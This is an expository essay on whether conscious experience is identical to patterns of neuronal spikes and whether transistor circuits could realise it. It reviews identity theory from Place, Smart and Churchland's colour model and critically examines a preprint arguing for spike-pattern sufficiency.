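# Is consciousness a pattern of neuronal spikes, and could transistors realise it?

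## What a spike is and what the identity claim says

Neurons, the signalling cells of the nervous system, influence one another mostly through brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. The identity claim is that a conscious state is a pattern of spikes, rather than merely something the pattern causes or accompanies. When a person sees a green light, for example, certain neurons fire at certain times, and on this view the seeing and the firing are the same event.

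The claim descends from the mind–brain identity theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* traces to papers by the philosophers U. T. Place and Herbert Feigl in the 1950s. They wrote about brain processes in general. Replacing "brain processes" with spikes makes the theory more exact and easier to refute. It also raises the question of whether a chip with the right pattern might have the experience, since computer chips run on electrical pulses too. The answer depends both on whether the identity holds and on whether a circuit of transistors can have the pattern the identity names, and a yes to one doesn't settle the other.

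### How a neuron fires

A typical neuron has branching input fibres (dendrites), a cell body, and a long output fibre (the axon). Its membrane keeps the inside electrically negative relative to the outside. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues' textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* gives this resting voltage as about −65 millivolts. Pumps in the membrane keep sodium ions concentrated outside the cell and potassium ions concentrated inside it.

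Inputs from other neurons push the voltage up or down. A single excitatory input raises it by about 1 millivolt, and a spike starts only at a threshold 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, so about 20 to 50 incoming spikes have to arrive close together before the neuron fires. At threshold, a runaway process begins. The rising voltage opens protein channels in the membrane that let in sodium ions. These carry positive charge, so they raise the voltage further, which opens more channels. Then the sodium channels shut off, potassium channels open, and potassium flows out and brings the voltage back down, in many neurons to slightly below its starting level. The spike is about 100 millivolts high and lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds. For a short time afterwards, no input, however strong, can set off another.

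The size of a spike depends on the neuron's membrane and hardly at all on the strength of its inputs. Textbooks call the spike "all-or-none" because a neuron fires either a full spike or none. The spike travels down the axon without fading and reaches the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. One cell in the cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others. At a chemical synapse, the most common kind, the spike releases transmitter molecules into a narrow gap. When these reach receptors on the far side, channels open and ions flow through, shifting the next neuron's voltage by about a millivolt.

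These small shifts, when they fall short of threshold, make up what neuroscientists call subthreshold activity. It goes on all the time between spikes, and it is graded: a stronger input makes a larger change. While inputs are few, their effects simply add, and Gerstner and colleagues write the voltage of neuron *i* at time *t* as

$$u_i(t) = u_{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \sum_f \varepsilon_{ij}(t - t_j^f)$$

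where $t_j^f$ is the time of the *f*-th spike from neuron *j*, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the small rise or fall which that spike causes in neuron *i*. The equation breaks down at threshold, where the pulse takes over. It also makes plain that spikes alone do not fix the subthreshold voltage, since the size and shape of each $\varepsilon$ depend on the synapse. Two brains could have the same spikes and differ below threshold.

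Nobody has settled which of these electrical properties matters most for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) lists several candidates besides spikes. It also notes that the signal in functional MRI, a common brain-scanning method, probably follows activity on the receiving side of synapses, whereas spikes belong to the sending side. A scan that changes with a person's experience is therefore only indirect evidence about spikes.

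### A pattern written out

All the spikes of a given neuron look much alike, so their shape carries no information; what counts is how many there are and when they come. This allows a drastic simplification. Each spike shrinks to a moment, the instant at which the voltage crosses threshold, and a spike pattern becomes a list of pairs (neuron, time) over a stated stretch of time. For three neurons A, B and C over 50 milliseconds, such a list might run:

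(A, 3), (B, 8), (A, 14), (C, 15), (B, 27), (A, 31), (C, 33), (B, 49)

The list doesn't show whether neuron A drives neuron C, even though C twice fires just after A. The same eight pairs would result if a fourth cell drove both, or if an experimenter forced every spike with an electrode. The list also omits the voltages between spikes, the wiring, and any record of neurons that could have fired but did not. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum name other processes that one might think relevant: calcium concentrations, transmitter release, and activity in the glial cells that surround neurons. Most of the dispute over the identity claim is about whether anything outside the list matters.

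*Spike-Pattern Sufficiency for Manifest Consciousness*, a preprint by Muniz, an independent researcher, defines a pattern in nearly this way but includes only spikes that can influence the behaviour under study, such as a spoken report. It leaves open which features of the list matter (exact times, order, synchrony or average rates). That may be harmless for his purposes, but an identity claim has to specify them, because otherwise we can't say whether two lists that differ by a tenth of a millisecond are the same pattern.

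### Correlation, causation, sufficiency, identity

The identity claim also depends on what "consciousness" means. Gidon and colleagues take it to be the experience of ourselves and our surroundings that fades in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Dreams are experiences, so the sleep in question is dreamless. They intend this as a rough description, not a strict definition. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, what it is like for someone to see red or have a toothache, from access consciousness, the availability of a state for reasoning, report and action. Experimenters depend heavily on reports, so much of their evidence about phenomenal consciousness comes through access consciousness.

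Correlation is the easiest link to find between firing and experience. Azvolinsky's *The Cellular Hallmarks of Consciousness* describes recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients, who reported whether they had seen a briefly flashed image. Both the strength and the timing of the firing correlated with conscious seeing. This doesn't establish that the firing is the experience. If some neural state were identical with an experience, the state's usual causes and effects would also correlate with that experience, as would an adequate supply of oxygen.

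A cause and its effect are two separate events. When someone presses a button, spikes in motor neurons cause muscles in the finger to contract, but a drug that blocks the junction between nerve and muscle can prevent the contraction without stopping the spikes. Gidon and colleagues start from the working hypothesis that spikes cause consciousness. Although this sounds like the identity claim, a strict identity theorist has to reject the wording, because nothing causes itself.

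One thing is sufficient for another if the second is present whenever the first is. Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, give the example of seeing a face, which is sufficient for being conscious but not necessary, since a person can be conscious with no face in view. The link in that example is logical. Owen and Guta argue that brain states are better understood as physically sufficient for experiences, meaning that the link depends on how nature works and can be discovered only by observation. They also explain that researchers looking for the neural correlates of consciousness usually claim only sufficiency because someone might see faces by means of one group of neurons, lose that group, and later see faces by means of another. The sufficiency claim about spikes is that a certain conscious state occurs whenever a certain pattern does, though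 the state might also occur without that pattern.

Place's example of identity was lightning, which is a motion of electric charges. People had to discover this, and "lightning" and "a motion of electric charges" differ in meaning, but the lightning in a storm is not something additional to the electrical discharge. Smart took up Place's idea in his 1959 paper *Sensations and Brain Processes* and distinguished identity from correlation: "You cannot correlate something with itself." Footprints can correlate with burglars because they are different things.

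If a sensation is strictly identical to a brain process, whatever is true of one is true of the other. So if the brain process is between someone's ears, the sensation is there too, a consequence Smart accepted. Likewise, if an experience is a spike pattern spread over 50 milliseconds and two hemispheres, the experience itself is spread over that time and both hemispheres.

No simple experiment can show whether a neural state causes an experience or is identical with it. If brain damage abolishes a neural state and an experience vanishes with it, the state may have been a necessary cause of the experience, or it may have been the experience itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on neuroscience adds a possibility in between, that the neural state constitutes the experience without being identical with it. The case for identity therefore has to rest partly on argument.

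### Types and tokens

Identity theories can be about tokens, which are particular instances, or types, which are kinds. The phrase "love and love and love" contains five word tokens but only two word types. According to a token theory, this morning's toothache is a particular burst of firing. According to a type theory, which claims more, that kind of toothache is that kind of firing in every case.

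Only the type theory bears on silicon. Even if each human toothache happens to be some burst of spikes, a toothache in a machine might be something else altogether. The claim that a conscious state *is* a spike pattern is a claim about types, and it means that the experience and the pattern always occur together. Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, notes that the theory implies a one–one relation between kinds of experience and kinds of brain state. If creatures with very different brains had experiences like ours, the relation would be one–many and the theory would be false. A critic can therefore challenge the identity claim with either a pattern that no experience accompanies or an experience that occurs without the pattern. Only the first would count against the sufficiency claim.

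A spike theorist must specify how alike two patterns have to be to count as the same type. A brain is very unlikely to repeat a long list of spikes exactly, so a theory that required exact repetition would make every experience the only one of its kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the identity theory offers a comparison with hedges clipped into peacocks, which have the same shape from a distance although no two have the same twigs. The spike theorist's description of a type must be coarse enough for today's toothache to match yesterday's, and fine enough to distinguish toothaches from itches.

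### Living neurons, or any material

On the narrow reading of the identity claim, "spike" means what it means in physiology, a pulse in the membrane of a living neuron. A chip has no living neurons, so it cannot have the pattern, and because the claim allows no experience without the pattern, the chip cannot have the experience either, however well it is engineered. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to restrict the claim to the experiences of humans and our animal relatives. A chip then could not have our toothaches, but the theory would leave open whether it could have conscious states of its own.

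On the broad reading, a spike is any timed, all-or-none event. Muniz counts biological action potentials, voltage pulses in neuromorphic chips (whose units exchange spike-like events and keep memory close to computation), and the flipping of a flag in software. This is a form of multiple realisation, in which one kind of state occurs in systems made of different materials. A chip with the right pattern would then have the experience, and the open question is whether a chip can have that pattern. Muniz argues only that the pattern is sufficient for consciousness, and only for "manifest" consciousness, the part of experience that affects behaviour. He also requires that an event in another material have the same downstream effects as the spike it replaces, and a list of neurons and spike times does not include those effects.

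| | Spikes in living neurons only | Timed all-or-none events in any material |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A chip cannot have the conscious state | A chip has the state if, and only if, it has the pattern |
| Sufficiency | Nothing follows about chips | A chip with the pattern has the state; a chip without it might have the state too |

A transistor is a small device made of semiconductor, usually silicon, with three terminals. The voltage or current at one terminal controls how much current flows between the other two. In digital chips, each transistor works as a switch that is either on or off, and the circuit treats these states as 1 and 0. Between these states, a small change at the controlling terminal produces a larger change in the output, so the transistor works as an amplifier. A single transistor does not behave like a neuron in either use, because it does not add up inputs over several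 milliseconds, fire a pulse and reset. Once switched on, it stays on for as long as the controlling voltage does. Engineers reproduce the neuron's behaviour by combining several transistors with a capacitor, which stores charge, in a circuit called a silicon neuron. An ordinary processor also produces many all-or-none events, but even on the broad reading, these would have to form the right pattern before they implied anything about experience.

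The identity claim has three main rivals. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats such disputes as disagreements about how detailed a description of a system must be to capture what consciousness depends on, and the rivals differ on this. Some philosophers and scientists think consciousness depends on causal organisation, meaning how the parts of a system affect one another, including what each would do if its inputs were different. On this view, any material with the right organisation will serve. Integrated information theory (IIT), which *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) applies to the meaning of patterns of activity, equates an experience with the structure of causes and effects that a physical system has upon itself. Others hold that consciousness depends on living tissue, which does things that no record of spikes includes.

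## The case that experiences are patterns of firing

### Place and Smart

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place defended the identity theory as a hypothesis that might turn out false. He was answering philosophers who thought logic alone could refute it. Pains and brain processes seemed to be different things, because a person can describe a pain while knowing nothing about brains, and we can suppose without contradiction that someone has a pain while nothing is going on in his brain. Place replied that "is" can tell us what something consists of, as well as define it. "His table is an old packing case" is true because of what the table happens to consist of, and he meant "consciousness is a brain process" in the same way.

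Correlation alone can't confirm such a hypothesis. The tides correlate with the phases of the moon, but we don't treat a record of tide levels as a record of the moon's phases. Place thought that his example of lightning differs because moving charges, together with physical theory, directly explain why a bystander reports a flash. The moon explains the tides, but it doesn't directly explain what the person measuring them observes. The test for the brain is whether neural processes can explain what people report about their experiences. Introspection doesn't have to reveal spikes, just as looking at lightning doesn't have to reveal electric charges.

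The physiologist Charles Sherrington doubted that anything in the cortex could account for what a person sees when looking at the sun. Place traced such doubts to what he called the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of treating a report of an experience as a description of an object. When someone reports a green afterimage, there is nothing green in front of them or in their brain, so if the report described a green object, that object would have no place in physics. Place took the report to mean that the person is having the sort of experience people normally have when they look at a patch of green light. Smart similarly analysed "I see an orange afterimage" as meaning roughly that something is going on like what goes on when I really see an orange. The report leaves open whether that "something" is a brain process or, as dualists hold, something over and above the physical. Smart admitted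 that his analysis has a weak point, because it requires people to notice that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect.

Place regarded the identity theory as an ordinary scientific hypothesis, and Smart partly agreed. He thought observation could show that sensations have to do with the brain rather than the heart or the liver, but that no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes produce experiences that are distinct from them and have no effects. He compared this to a choice geologists faced in the nineteenth century, when the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the earth about 4000 BC, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence could refute Gosse, but geologists ignored him because his theory left millions of facts unexplained.

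Smart argued that epiphenomenalism has the same fault. It needs many basic laws, each linking an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons to a sensation. He expected any new basic laws of physics to concern simple things such as particles, and he found laws about whole brains unbelievable. Feigl called sensations attached to the rest of science by such laws "nomological danglers". Smart called these remarks "largely a confession of faith". His appeal to simplicity works only if both theories account for the facts, and a dualist thinks that the identity theory leaves out the most obvious fact, how a pain feels.

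### Sensations as firing rates

Neither man could say which brain processes are sensations. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, Paul Churchland (1985) described how to find out, based on how new theories have absorbed old ones. Scientists identified the temperature of a gas with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules because that energy has nearly all the causes and effects that people had ascribed to temperature. When the match is poor, scientists drop the old property, as they dropped caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be. On Churchland's account, neuroscience would be justified in identifying sensations with firing if it found kinds of firing that match the kinds of sensation in their causes, their effects and their similarities to one another.

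As an invented example, Churchland supposes that a sensation of red is a firing frequency of 90 hertz in what he calls the gamma network. (Francis Crick and Christof Koch later proposed in earnest that rhythmic firing at around 40 hertz goes with awareness.) Churchland suggests more seriously that colour sensations resemble chords. An untrained listener hears a chord as a single sound, while a trained musician hears the notes in it. Colour sensations might likewise have three elements that nobody has yet learned to notice.

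Churchland uses the comparison against Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has lived only in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, yet it seems that she would still learn something on first seeing a ripe tomato. Churchland replies that the argument uses "know" in two senses. Knowing neuroscience means mastering a set of sentences, while knowing what red looks like means having a certain representation in one's visual system, so Mary could come to know the same brain state in a new way. He adds that she might even recognise her first red sensation as 90-hertz firing, much as a skilled musician can imagine an unfamiliar chord from a list of its notes. Sydney Shoemaker's *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* grants that people might learn to make such reports. But this skill wouldn't favour the identity theory,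 because even if firing merely caused sensations, people could learn to infer the firing from the sensation, as a doctor learns to infer a fever from a flushed face.

### Colour as three numbers

Churchland worked out a detailed case in *Chimerical colors*, a 2005 paper that is also a chapter of his book *Neurophilosophy at Work*. It uses a model of colour vision that bears the names of Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson. The retina has three types of cone cell, which respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths. Let *L*, *M* and *S* be their activity as a percentage of the maximum, and let *B* be the brightness of the surroundings on the same scale. Signals from the cones excite or inhibit three further kinds of cell, known as opponent cells because each one weighs some inputs against others:

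$$A_{G/R} = 50 + \frac{L - M}{2}$$

$$A_{B/Y} = 50 + \frac{L + M}{4} - \frac{S}{2}$$

$$A_{W/B} = 50 + \frac{L + M + S}{6} - \frac{B}{2}$$

Opponent cells fire at between zero and roughly 100 spikes a second, so percentages of that range are also approximate firing rates. Every cell rests at 50 percent. The green/red cell rises above 50 for reddish light and falls below it for greenish light. The blue/yellow cell rises for yellow and falls for blue, and the white/black cell rises for areas lighter than their surroundings and falls for darker ones.

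For a surface with *L* = 5, *M* = 40 and *S* = 50, in surroundings of brightness 31.7, the green/red cell fires at 50 + (5 − 40)/2 = 32.5. The blue/yellow cell fires at 50 + 45/4 − 25 = 36.25, and the white/black cell at 50 + 95/6 − 31.7/2, which is 50. Churchland describes the colour with these values as a dull middle green. If the lighting improves and all four inputs rise by 10, the three outputs stay the same because the increases cancel. The model therefore explains why a grey-green object looks grey-green both in sunlight and in a gloomy forest.

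Three firing rates, each between 0 and 100, can be plotted as a point in a cube. Ordinary surfaces produce only some of the possible combinations. When the equations allow for cells that resist being pushed to their extremes, those combinations form a spindle with white at the top and black at the bottom. Its equator tilts, so pure yellow lies higher than pure blue. Albert Munsell had already produced almost the same shape by arranging colours according to how alike they look. Churchland explains the agreement by proposing that a person's colour experience at any point in the visual field is identical to the three firing rates at the corresponding point in one of the brain's maps of the retina.

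For Churchland, the experience depends on the firing and not on what causes it. He imagines a surgeon who reverses the effects of the *L* and *M* cones on the green/red cells and changes nothing else. Tomatoes would then produce the firing that leaves used to produce, and on his view they would look green.

This identity uses average firing rates and ignores the exact times of spikes. But a rate doesn't exist at an instant. A cell that fires 36 times a second produces only about two spikes in 50 milliseconds, so the rate has to be an average over a longer period or over many similar cells. Churchland also leaves open where these cells are, mentioning cells in the retina, the relay station between the eye and the cortex, and a region of the visual cortex called V4.

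A bigger difficulty for identifying colour experiences with patterns of spikes is that cones don't spike. Their voltage varies smoothly with the light. Churchland considers this irrelevant to the basic model and measures the activity of all cells in percentages. But if it is irrelevant, the model would fit colour experience just as well if the opponent cells used smooth voltages too. The fit therefore supports identifying colour experiences with the activity levels of certain cells, whether or not those levels are rates of spiking, as they are in the opponent cells.

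### Colours that no surface can have

An opponent cell can't stay far from its resting level for long. Churchland's example is a red circle that gives the values (50, 95, 50), in the order blue/yellow, green/red, white/black. If someone stares at it for about twenty seconds, the middle value sinks to about 55, a loss of 40. If they then look at a mid-grey surface, which normally gives (50, 50, 50), the tired cells give (50, 10, 50), which is the code for green, and they see a green circle. The same method works for any pair of colours, by adding the change that staring has produced to the normal values of whatever the person looks at next.

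Some of these sums fall outside the spindle. Staring at bright yellow drives the blue/yellow cells close to 100 and tires them. If they too lose 40 points, a black surface, normally (50, 50, 0), will give (10, 50, 0). No surface can produce those values in a rested eye. To bring the blue/yellow cell down to 10, the short-wavelength cones must be at 80 or more, and then the white/black cell can't fall below 50 + 80/6 − 100/2, or about 13. The model predicts an experience that is as dark as black and also plainly blue. Churchland calls such colours chimerical, and this one "stygian" blue.

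| Stare at | Then look at | Predicted values, for a loss of 40 | Predicted experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | mid-grey | (50, 10, 50) | an ordinary green |
| yellow | black | (10, 50, 0) | a blue as dark as black |
| red | white | (50, 10, 100) | a green as bright as white, which seems to glow |
| pale blue-green | pure orange | towards the corner (100, 100, 50) | an orange stronger than any surface has |

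The model also predicts that attempts to produce an extra-strong red or green will do little, because pure red and pure green already lie near the walls of the cube. It predicts how afterimages fade as well. If a person reaches stygian blue by staring at yellow and then looking at black, the patch should lose its blueness and stay dark. If they reach it by staring at white and then looking at pure blue, the patch should lose its darkness and stay blue.

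According to Churchland, people who try this with his colour plates will see what the model predicts, although he warns that the dark version of yellow may look like an unfamiliar brown. His 53 sample colours give 2,809 pairings of a colour to stare at with a background, and he says that he tested 280 of them and found the model strikingly accurate. Those 280 were ordinary afterimages, and Churchland, the only observer, knew what he ought to see. He also tells readers that they may have to resist judging the stygian patch slightly brighter than the black around it. That may be good advice, but it steers observers on the point in dispute. Churchland says that nobody should accept the theory because of such private trials, and he asks visual psychologists to run proper experiments on many people who don't know the predictions.

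He thinks the results hardly matter to his argument with other philosophers. Jackson, Thomas Nagel and others had maintained that no physical theory could predict the quality of an experience, and this theory makes such predictions in detail, whether or not they turn out to be correct.

### What the match in structure supports

Churchland calls his predictions an empirical test of the identity theory, but they test it in one direction only. If people who tired their blue/yellow cells and then looked at black saw only black, that would be evidence against his pairing of colours with firing rates. If they see stygian blue, a blue as dark as black, that doesn't favour the identity theory over a dualism with a law that pairs each trio of rates with a colour experience, and similar trios with similar experiences. For the values (10, 50, 0), that law also predicts stygian blue. Philosophers who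 think that the cells' function matters, rather than their being neurons, can use the same equations. Churchland accepts that other explanations of the match are possible, and defends his own on the grounds of how much it unifies.

The match does count against the idea that the qualities of experience are unrelated to how the brain is organised. For instance, pure yellow looks lighter than pure blue. In the equations, this is because yellow light fully drives two of the three cone types and blue light only one, so yellow adds about 33 points to the white/black cell and blue about 17. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* credits C. L. Hardin and Austen Clark with finding a number of such differences between hues that have a physiological basis. Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, reviewed studies of human vision and concluded that they explain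 some facts about how things look but leave a gap between the physical account and the feel of the experience.

The gap shows when someone asks why the values (50, 100, 50) should go with the look of red, and not with the look of green or with no experience at all. Churchland thinks the question is confused because it asks for a law connecting two things, when he has proposed that there is only one. It is like asking why snow is always found with *neige*, the French word for the same thing. He is right if the identity holds, but his reply assumes that it does, so it gives a dualist no new reason to accept it.

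### From correlation to identity

More recent identity theorists have tried to supply the reason by an inference to the best explanation. Suppose that pain occurs when, and only when, a certain kind of firing occurs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) compares this to the correlation between Clark Kent's appearances and Superman's. That correlation makes sense if the two are one man, just as the correlation between pain and firing makes sense if the pain is the firing. Anyone who denies that the pain is the firing seems to be left with no explanation of why they occur together.

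Jaegwon Kim attacked the inference in *Explanatory Arguments for Type Physicalism and Why They Don’t Work*. An explanation normally leads from one fact to another, but the identity only lets us describe the same fact in other words. Substituting it into "whenever this firing occurs, pain occurs" gives "whenever this firing occurs, this firing occurs", which needed no explaining. *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* turns a similar complaint into a dilemma. Either the correlations are trivial and there is nothing to explain, or the identity is itself a bare fact, no better off than the dualist's laws.

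Defenders reply that an explanation addresses a fact as described in a particular way. "Clark Kent is Clark Kent" is uninformative, yet a reporter who learns that Kent is Superman comes to understand why one of them always leaves before the other arrives. But the reporter also relies on other facts, such as that one man can't be in two places and has to change his clothes. The corresponding explanation for pain would be that the patient's report agrees with the electrode reading because a single burst of firing causes both. An epiphenomenalist can give the same explanation and add that the firing also causes a pain. The identity theorist leaves out this last claim, so the argument again depends on Smart's appeal to simplicity.

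*Identités psychophysiques* suggests starting instead from the premise that experiences have physical effects, as when a toothache makes someone reach for the telephone. An epiphenomenalist can't accept that premise, so an argument based on it might succeed where the argument from correlations failed.

### Whether pain and firing could come apart

Place and Smart both said that the identity they proposed was contingent, meaning that it was true but might have been false. In lectures published in 1972 as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that such an identity cannot be contingent. "Pain" refers to the same thing in every possible situation, and so does the scientific name for a kind of firing. So if pain is the firing, neither can occur without the other. Yet it seems quite possible for the firing to occur in someone who feels nothing, or for someone to feel pain without the firing.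 If either is really possible, pain is not the firing.

Scientific identities often seem contingent in this way, and Kripke offered an explanation. Heat is the motion of molecules, but we seem able to imagine that motion without heat. Kripke said that we are really imagining molecular motion that gives no one the sensation of heat, and mistaking this for an absence of heat. This explanation fails for pain. Heat can exist without the sensation of heat, but there is no pain without the feeling of pain, and whatever feels like pain is pain. So the identity theorist needs another explanation of why the identity between pain and a pattern of firing seems contingent.

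Smart gave an early form of the usual reply. He considered the objection that he could imagine turning to stone and still having aches. He answered that he could also imagine that lightning is not an electrical discharge, and that this shows only that the two expressions differ in meaning. Churchland makes a related point with aspirin. John may know that aspirin relieves pain without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid does, although they are the same substance.

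Later philosophers, among them Brian Loar and David Papineau, proposed an explanation of why the identity still appears contingent even to someone who accepts it. We can think of a pain by recognising, remembering or imagining it, without thinking of cells. We can also think of it as a rate of firing in certain neurons. We can't deduce either thought from the other by reasoning alone, so we can affirm one and deny the other without contradicting ourselves. If this is right, the pain and the firing would seem separable whether or not they were identical, so the appearance of contingency is no evidence against the identity theory.

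David Chalmers has challenged these philosophers to explain in physical terms why people have such concepts. If they can't, he argues, the gap has only moved from pain to how we think about pain. Churchland avoids the dispute by denying Kripke's starting point, that identities are necessary. He thinks scientists never needed necessity to identify light with electromagnetic waves, and he considers talk of it a philosophical extravagance. Few philosophers now agree with him, since most accept that a thing could not have failed to be itself.

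A successful reply to Kripke would remove an objection to the claim that experiences are patterns of firing, but it wouldn't give the claim any positive support. Opponents also don't have to rely on merely possible cases. Hilary Putnam pointed out that one real octopus that felt pain without the right kind of firing would refute the claim.

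## The argument that experience can reach behaviour only through spikes

Smart and Churchland both ultimately relied on simplicity, whereas Muniz starts from the fact that people talk about their experiences. He posted his preprint to PhilArchive in July 2025. It has not been peer reviewed, but it is an unusually explicit defence of the sufficiency claim.

### Two premises

The first premise is that conscious states help cause what people do, including what they say about those states. Someone says "my tooth hurts" partly because it hurts. The second premise is that the brain ultimately affects behaviour only through which neurons spike and when. A difference between two experiences can therefore affect behaviour only through a difference in spikes. Muniz concludes that where the spikes are the same, the experience is the same, at least in every respect that affects behaviour.

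The second premise extends Sherrington's 1906 principle that anything in the brain that moves a muscle has to act on motor neurons, which he called the final common path. Muniz goes through a dozen kinds of influence on behaviour, including hormones, immune signals and glial cells, and finds none that bypasses spikes. In one example, researchers activated glial cells in the hypothalamus and the animals ate three to four times as much, because the glial cells increased the firing of neurons that promote hunger. Muniz excludes apparent exceptions, such as drugs that block the junction between nerve and muscle, by assuming that the body stays the same.

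He supports the first premise by pointing out that doctors and scientists treat a clear-headed person's reports as the best evidence of what that person feels, and calibrate instruments such as anaesthesia monitors against them. In doing so, he thinks, they assume that experiences affect reports.

### The epiphenomenalist's answer

Epiphenomenalists deny the first premise because they think firing causes both the toothache and the words "my tooth hurts". Muniz objects that experience and report would then agree only by an enormous and permanent coincidence. But two effects of one cause can agree reliably. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, although it has no effect on the weather, because a drop in air pressure causes both. An epiphenomenalist who believes in a law linking firing to experience can explain the agreement in the same way.

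Muniz tries to rule out a common cause on statistical grounds. If one were responsible, reports would no longer vary with experience among cases where the common cause was in the same state. He says they still do. Establishing this would require measuring both the common cause and the experience, the latter by some means other than the report. Nobody has done either, so nobody has observed the variation he describes.

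A better reason to accept the premise is that the alternative, epiphenomenalism, is hard to believe, though it isn't contradictory. If it is true, people with the same firing would have written the same poems about grief even if nobody had ever felt any. Epiphenomenalism also threatens the conclusion less than one might expect, because someone who thinks that patterns of spikes produce experiences by a law of nature already accepts that the patterns are sufficient for them. The more serious objections come from people who accept both premises.

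### Which experiences and which spikes

Muniz's conclusion covers only manifest consciousness, the part of experience that affects behaviour. How large that part is depends on how people report the experience. Someone allowed to say only "yes, I am conscious" leaves out nearly everything, but they leave out less if they can describe the colour of the wall, their boredom and their tiredness, and their rhythm of speech and facial expressions reveal still more. Muniz sets aside any difference in experience too slight to affect any of this behaviour.

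Part of the conclusion is true by definition, since a difference in experience that never changes behaviour doesn't count. The substantial part is his claim that the spikes also determine whether there is any experience at all. He thinks the difference between being conscious and not is too large to leave the performance unchanged.

He counts only the spikes within what he calls the behaviourally decisive window, the shortest period before the behaviour that contains every spike able to affect it. When someone presses a button in response to a flash of light, the window might last a fraction of a second. But when someone describes a dream at breakfast, the spikes that stored the memory fired hours earlier. Taken literally, the definition extends the window through the night, and perhaps back decades, since spikes in childhood helped the person learn to talk.

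Muniz would find the edge of the window by shifting spikes very slightly and seeing how far back in time the shifts stop affecting the report. But he estimates that the brain can't detect shifts that small, so they wouldn't affect the report no matter when the spikes occurred. He says his argument doesn't depend on how long the window is, but a test of it would, because experimenters have to know which spikes to record.

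### How closely two patterns must match

No copy of a pattern will be exact, so Muniz sets two tolerances. The first, δ, is the finest precision with which researchers have seen any neuron repeat a spike. He puts it at about 0.15 milliseconds, a figure from the sensory neurons of insects, and treats it as a physical bound, because random events in ion channels and synapses always disturb the timing a little. If someone records a finer precision, δ shrinks accordingly. The second tolerance, ε, limits the gap between each spike in the original and the corresponding spike in the copy:

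$$\max_k \left| t_k^{\text{copy}} - t_k^{\text{original}} \right| \le \varepsilon$$

He predicts that the copy will have the same manifest experience whenever ε is no larger than δ. If neuron A fires at 3 milliseconds in the original, it has to fire between 2.85 and 3.15 milliseconds in the copy. If even one spike falls outside its range, the prediction no longer applies, although the copy might still have the experience.

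The figure of 0.15 milliseconds measures how regularly a neuron fires, but Muniz also uses it as a limit on what the brain can detect, which is a different quantity. People locate sounds partly by the difference in arrival time between the two ears, and good listeners can detect differences of around 0.01 milliseconds by combining the spikes of many neurons. So a shift well below 0.15 milliseconds can change what someone hears. This doesn't refute his prediction, because hearing the sound in a different place also changes which neurons fire later on, and a faithful copy would have to match those later spikes too.

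Existing implants work with much coarser timing. One that Muniz cites copied activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, in steps of 50 milliseconds, more than 300 times his bound, and patients' memory improved. He concedes that researchers in such studies haven't systematically asked patients to rate their experiences, so the studies show how much imprecision memory can tolerate but don't test the effect on experience.

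### The proposed refutation

Muniz says an intervention would prove him wrong if it changed someone's report or behaviour while every spike in the window stayed within δ of its usual time. He suggests blocking calcium waves in glial cells or applying electric fields to the brain. Since nobody can record every spike, he proposes testing in three stages. Experimenters would first compare the average activity of whole regions, then follow 10,000 to 100,000 individual neurons, and finally track a million or more spikes to within a fraction of a millisecond, using equipment that does not yet exist.

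Even a recording of 100,000 neurons would cover only about one in every 860,000 in a human brain. A defender could blame any surprising result on unrecorded neurons, although Muniz expects this excuse to become less plausible as recordings improve.

The test also has a more basic problem. To say different words, a person must contract different muscles, or the same muscles at different times, so the motor neurons must fire differently. Those spikes are part of the pattern. As long as the body stays the same, a changed report could accompany an unchanged pattern only if muscles could move without motor neurons. The test could therefore refute the second premise, but it does not test the step from the premises to the conclusion. Critics of that step think the same spikes might occur with a different experience, or with none. The report would then be the same, so the test would not detect the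 difference.

### Forcing the spikes

Suppose an experience is a process that causes spikes, such as a slow change of voltage across many dendrites. Both premises could then be true, because the experience would help cause the report, and would do so only by making neurons fire. But an experimenter who used electrodes to make the same neurons fire at the same times would get the same report, whether or not the slow change of voltage took place. (Replaying a whole recorded pattern, as in the thought experiment by Gidon and colleagues, is the extreme case.) Similarly, a visitor can ring an electric doorbell only by sending current along a wire, but an electrician who sends the same current can ring it when nobody is at the door.

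The same gap appears in the formal version of the argument. Muniz writes

$$U \perp\!\!\!\perp \Lambda \mid \mathrm{SEP}_T, K, X$$

where *U* is the behaviour, Λ is everything else in the brain that might matter (voltages, hormones, glial cells), SEP<sub>T</sub> is the spike pattern in the window, *K* is the instructions for reporting, and *X* is the circumstances. The formula means that once we know the spikes, the instructions and the circumstances, knowing Λ tells us nothing more about the behaviour. That is plausible. The conclusion requires the same formula with the experience in place of *U*, and neither premise supplies it. For all the premises tell us, the experience might be part of Λ.

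Muniz replies that many histories can lead to the same spikes, so an experience that depended on the history would make no difference to what a person reports. He regards this as epiphenomenalism, which the first premise excludes.

He is right that a person whose spikes were forced would say "my tooth hurts" with or without a toothache, so no answer could settle whether they had one. But it doesn't follow that they would have one. The first premise requires toothaches to help cause such reports in normal conditions, and they can do so even if an electrode occasionally causes a report instead. Muniz himself limits the premise to sincere reports by clear-headed people, and a report forced by electrodes hardly qualifies.

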